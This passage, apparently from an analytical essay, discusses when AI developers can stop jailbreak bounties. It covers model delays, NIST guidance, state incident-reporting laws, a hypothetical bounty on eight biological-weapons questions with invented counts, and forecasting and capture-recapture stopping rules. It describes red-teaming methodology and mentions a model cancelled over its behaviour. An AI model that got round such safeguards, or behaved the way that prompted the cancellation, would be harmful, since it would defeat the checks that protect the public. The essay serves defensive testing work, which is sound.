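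Developers have also held models back. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved, and on 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced a delay to its next model. Reports differ on what Anthropic delayed. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that it had delayed training by at least six weeks, while *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (CyberScoop, 2026) reported that it had delayed release. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

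Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the decision, and that the company might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Setting a review date and then making a judgement is cruder than using a forecast, but it can take into account work on security and alignment that a count of jailbreaks would not measure.

NIST recommends planning for changes and failures of this kind. In its June 2026 announcement of Vassilev's proof, NIST called for an end to "one and done" security, in which a developer tests a system, approves it and moves on. It said red teams should search constantly for new adversarial prompts, developers should keep updating guardrails against them, and operators should be ready to limit damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The record of 2026, which includes safeguards that changed within two days of a release and a filter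 that stayed off for 11 months, supports this advice at least as well as the proof does.

A company that follows NIST's advice can close individual campaigns but must continue the search as a whole, so whenever it stops one bounty, it must also decide where its testers should look next.

### Reporting and audit laws

Three American states are adding legal duties to these voluntary frameworks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers.

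New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

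These laws will produce little data for a forecast. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident means something like a death or injury caused by losing control of a model, so almost everything a red team counts falls below the threshold. A developer's quarterly totals would be mostly zeros, and ARIMA would forecast more zeros. The 15-day reporting period also starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so the rule speeds up disclosure but can't reveal a failure that nobody has noticed.

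The laws could still affect how a developer uses a forecast. In California, a company that wrote a forecast-based stopping rule into its published framework would have to follow it. In Illinois, an auditor might ask for a record of how accurate the forecasts had been. Few developers would have one unless they had kept testing past the stopping point set by the forecast.

### A bounty that a forecast could help close

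A developer could collect such a record with a narrow bounty. Suppose it wants to know when to stop paying outsiders to look for prompts that get a model to answer any of eight forbidden questions about biological weapons. It gives participants a private copy of the model and keeps that copy's weights, instructions, filters, tools and token limit unchanged. The developer can then repair the public version at once while the count continues, rather than leave known jailbreaks open to keep the data consistent.

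A prompt counts only if it works in at least five of 20 reruns, because a model's answers vary. Two prompts are the same finding if they use the same technique on the same question. The developer writes down its list of techniques, with examples, before the bounty opens. Two reviewers apply the list without seeing submission dates, because they might otherwise become stricter as the weeks pass and so flatten the curve.

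The first person to report a finding gets the full reward. Anyone else who reports it independently gets a tenth, and the developer keeps all findings secret until the end. A bounty that pays only the first finder gives people little reason to report repeats, which both Good-Turing estimation and capture-recapture need.

Each window is 5,000 logged attempts on the copy, however many days they take. No participant may make more than 500 of them, so one automated attacker can't fill a window. A window costs $20,000 and a finding is worth $40,000 to the developer, so testing pays for itself as long as the next window is expected to produce at least half a finding.

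Suppose the bounty runs for 24 windows and produces these counts:

8, 6, 7, 4, 5, 3, 4, 2, 3, 1, 2, 2, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0

Before the bounty opens, the developer chooses three stopping rules to compare. The simple rule stops testing after two windows in a row with no new findings. The other two stop it when an ARIMA model forecasts less than half a finding for the next window. One uses the AR(1) with a coefficient of 0.75 and a mean of zero. The other uses the ARIMA equivalent of exponential smoothing, with a weight of 0.25 on the latest count. The developer keeps testing past each rule's stopping point to count the findings it would have missed by stopping there.

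| Stopping rule | Stops after window | Findings missed by window 24 | Cost of testing plus missed findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1) forecast | 13 | 3 | $380,000 |
| Two empty windows | 18 | 1 | $400,000 |
| Smoothing forecast | 21 | 0 | $420,000 |

The AR(1) rule scores best here because in practice it stops at the first empty window, not because it forecasts well. After any empty window, it predicts zero findings in every later one. Its lead is worth only half a finding. If window 14 had produced two findings instead of one, the rule of two empty windows would have scored best.

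The developer should score the forecasts as well as the decisions, because one campaign yields only one stopping decision per rule, which is far too little to choose between the rules. After window 12, the smoothing model would have predicted 16 findings over the next six windows and the AR(1) about five. The actual number was two, so a forecast of zero would have been closer than either. These counts are invented, and a different series could favour either model. Until a forecast has beaten the simple rule over several campaigns, the developer should use the simple rule to decide when to stop and run the forecast alongside it, much as AISI suggests trying optstop on live evaluations before giving it control.

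### Testing the plateau with a fresh team

When the count has flattened, a second team attacks the same frozen copy without seeing any of the 50 findings, and it should use different methods. If it makes 12 findings and 11 are already known, the capture-recapture estimate of the total is about 55. If only six are already known, the estimate is 100, and the bounty should reopen.

The developer has to set the limit in advance, for example by deciding to reopen the bounty if more than a fifth of the second team's findings are new. A small sample can mislead too. Even if all 12 findings were already known, up to 22% of what such a team would eventually find could be new, at 95% confidence. Bringing that figure below 10% would take 29 findings, all of them already known.

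Anthropic's experience suggests that a new searcher is worth the money. In February 2026, the company set a goal of building an internal method that found jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty participants together. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it had only "moderate confidence" of success. By October, it had compared an automated red-teaming system with bounties that ran from 20 April to 11 September. The comparison covered eight questions and three generations of Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier, and matched it in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

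Anthropic judged the contest itself, and the best submission measures something different from the number of distinct jailbreaks. Still, a bounty whose count had levelled off in September could clearly have missed stronger attacks. The classifiers also went through three generations in less than five months, so a single curve for the whole period would have mixed results from at least three targets. A developer that uses an automated system as its fresh team should keep the bounty's submissions out of the system's training data so the two searches stay independent.

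### When the bounty reopens and what closing it permits

The developer should list in advance the events that will reopen the bounty:

- It changes the weights, instructions, filters, tools or token limit of the version it wants to draw conclusions about.
- It changes what counts as a forbidden answer.
- Somebody publishes a new technique, or a much stronger attack model becomes available.
- A user, a researcher or the company's own monitoring turns up a finding that the bounty missed.
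- Another developer reports a similar failure, as OpenAI did in July 2026.
- Ninety days pass, which allows for better elicitation.

Most of these will happen often. At the recent pace of releases, the first alone would reopen the bounty every few months. When the bounty reopens, the developer can first rerun the 50 old findings on the new version and give a fresh team a few windows, then pay for a full 24-window campaign only if the team finds something new.

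Once the developer closes the bounty, it can move the money to another class of failure. It can also publish the result, with the number of attempts and the fresh team's findings, so that others can judge how hard people looked. It should keep a standing reward for new reports, because attackers will keep searching.

The developer can't use the closed bounty as a reason to release the model. The campaign covered only eight questions and ignored prompts that work less than a quarter of the time, which a persistent attacker can still use. The developer also has to keep monitoring the public version, because its filters may by then differ from those on the copy the bounty hunters attacked.
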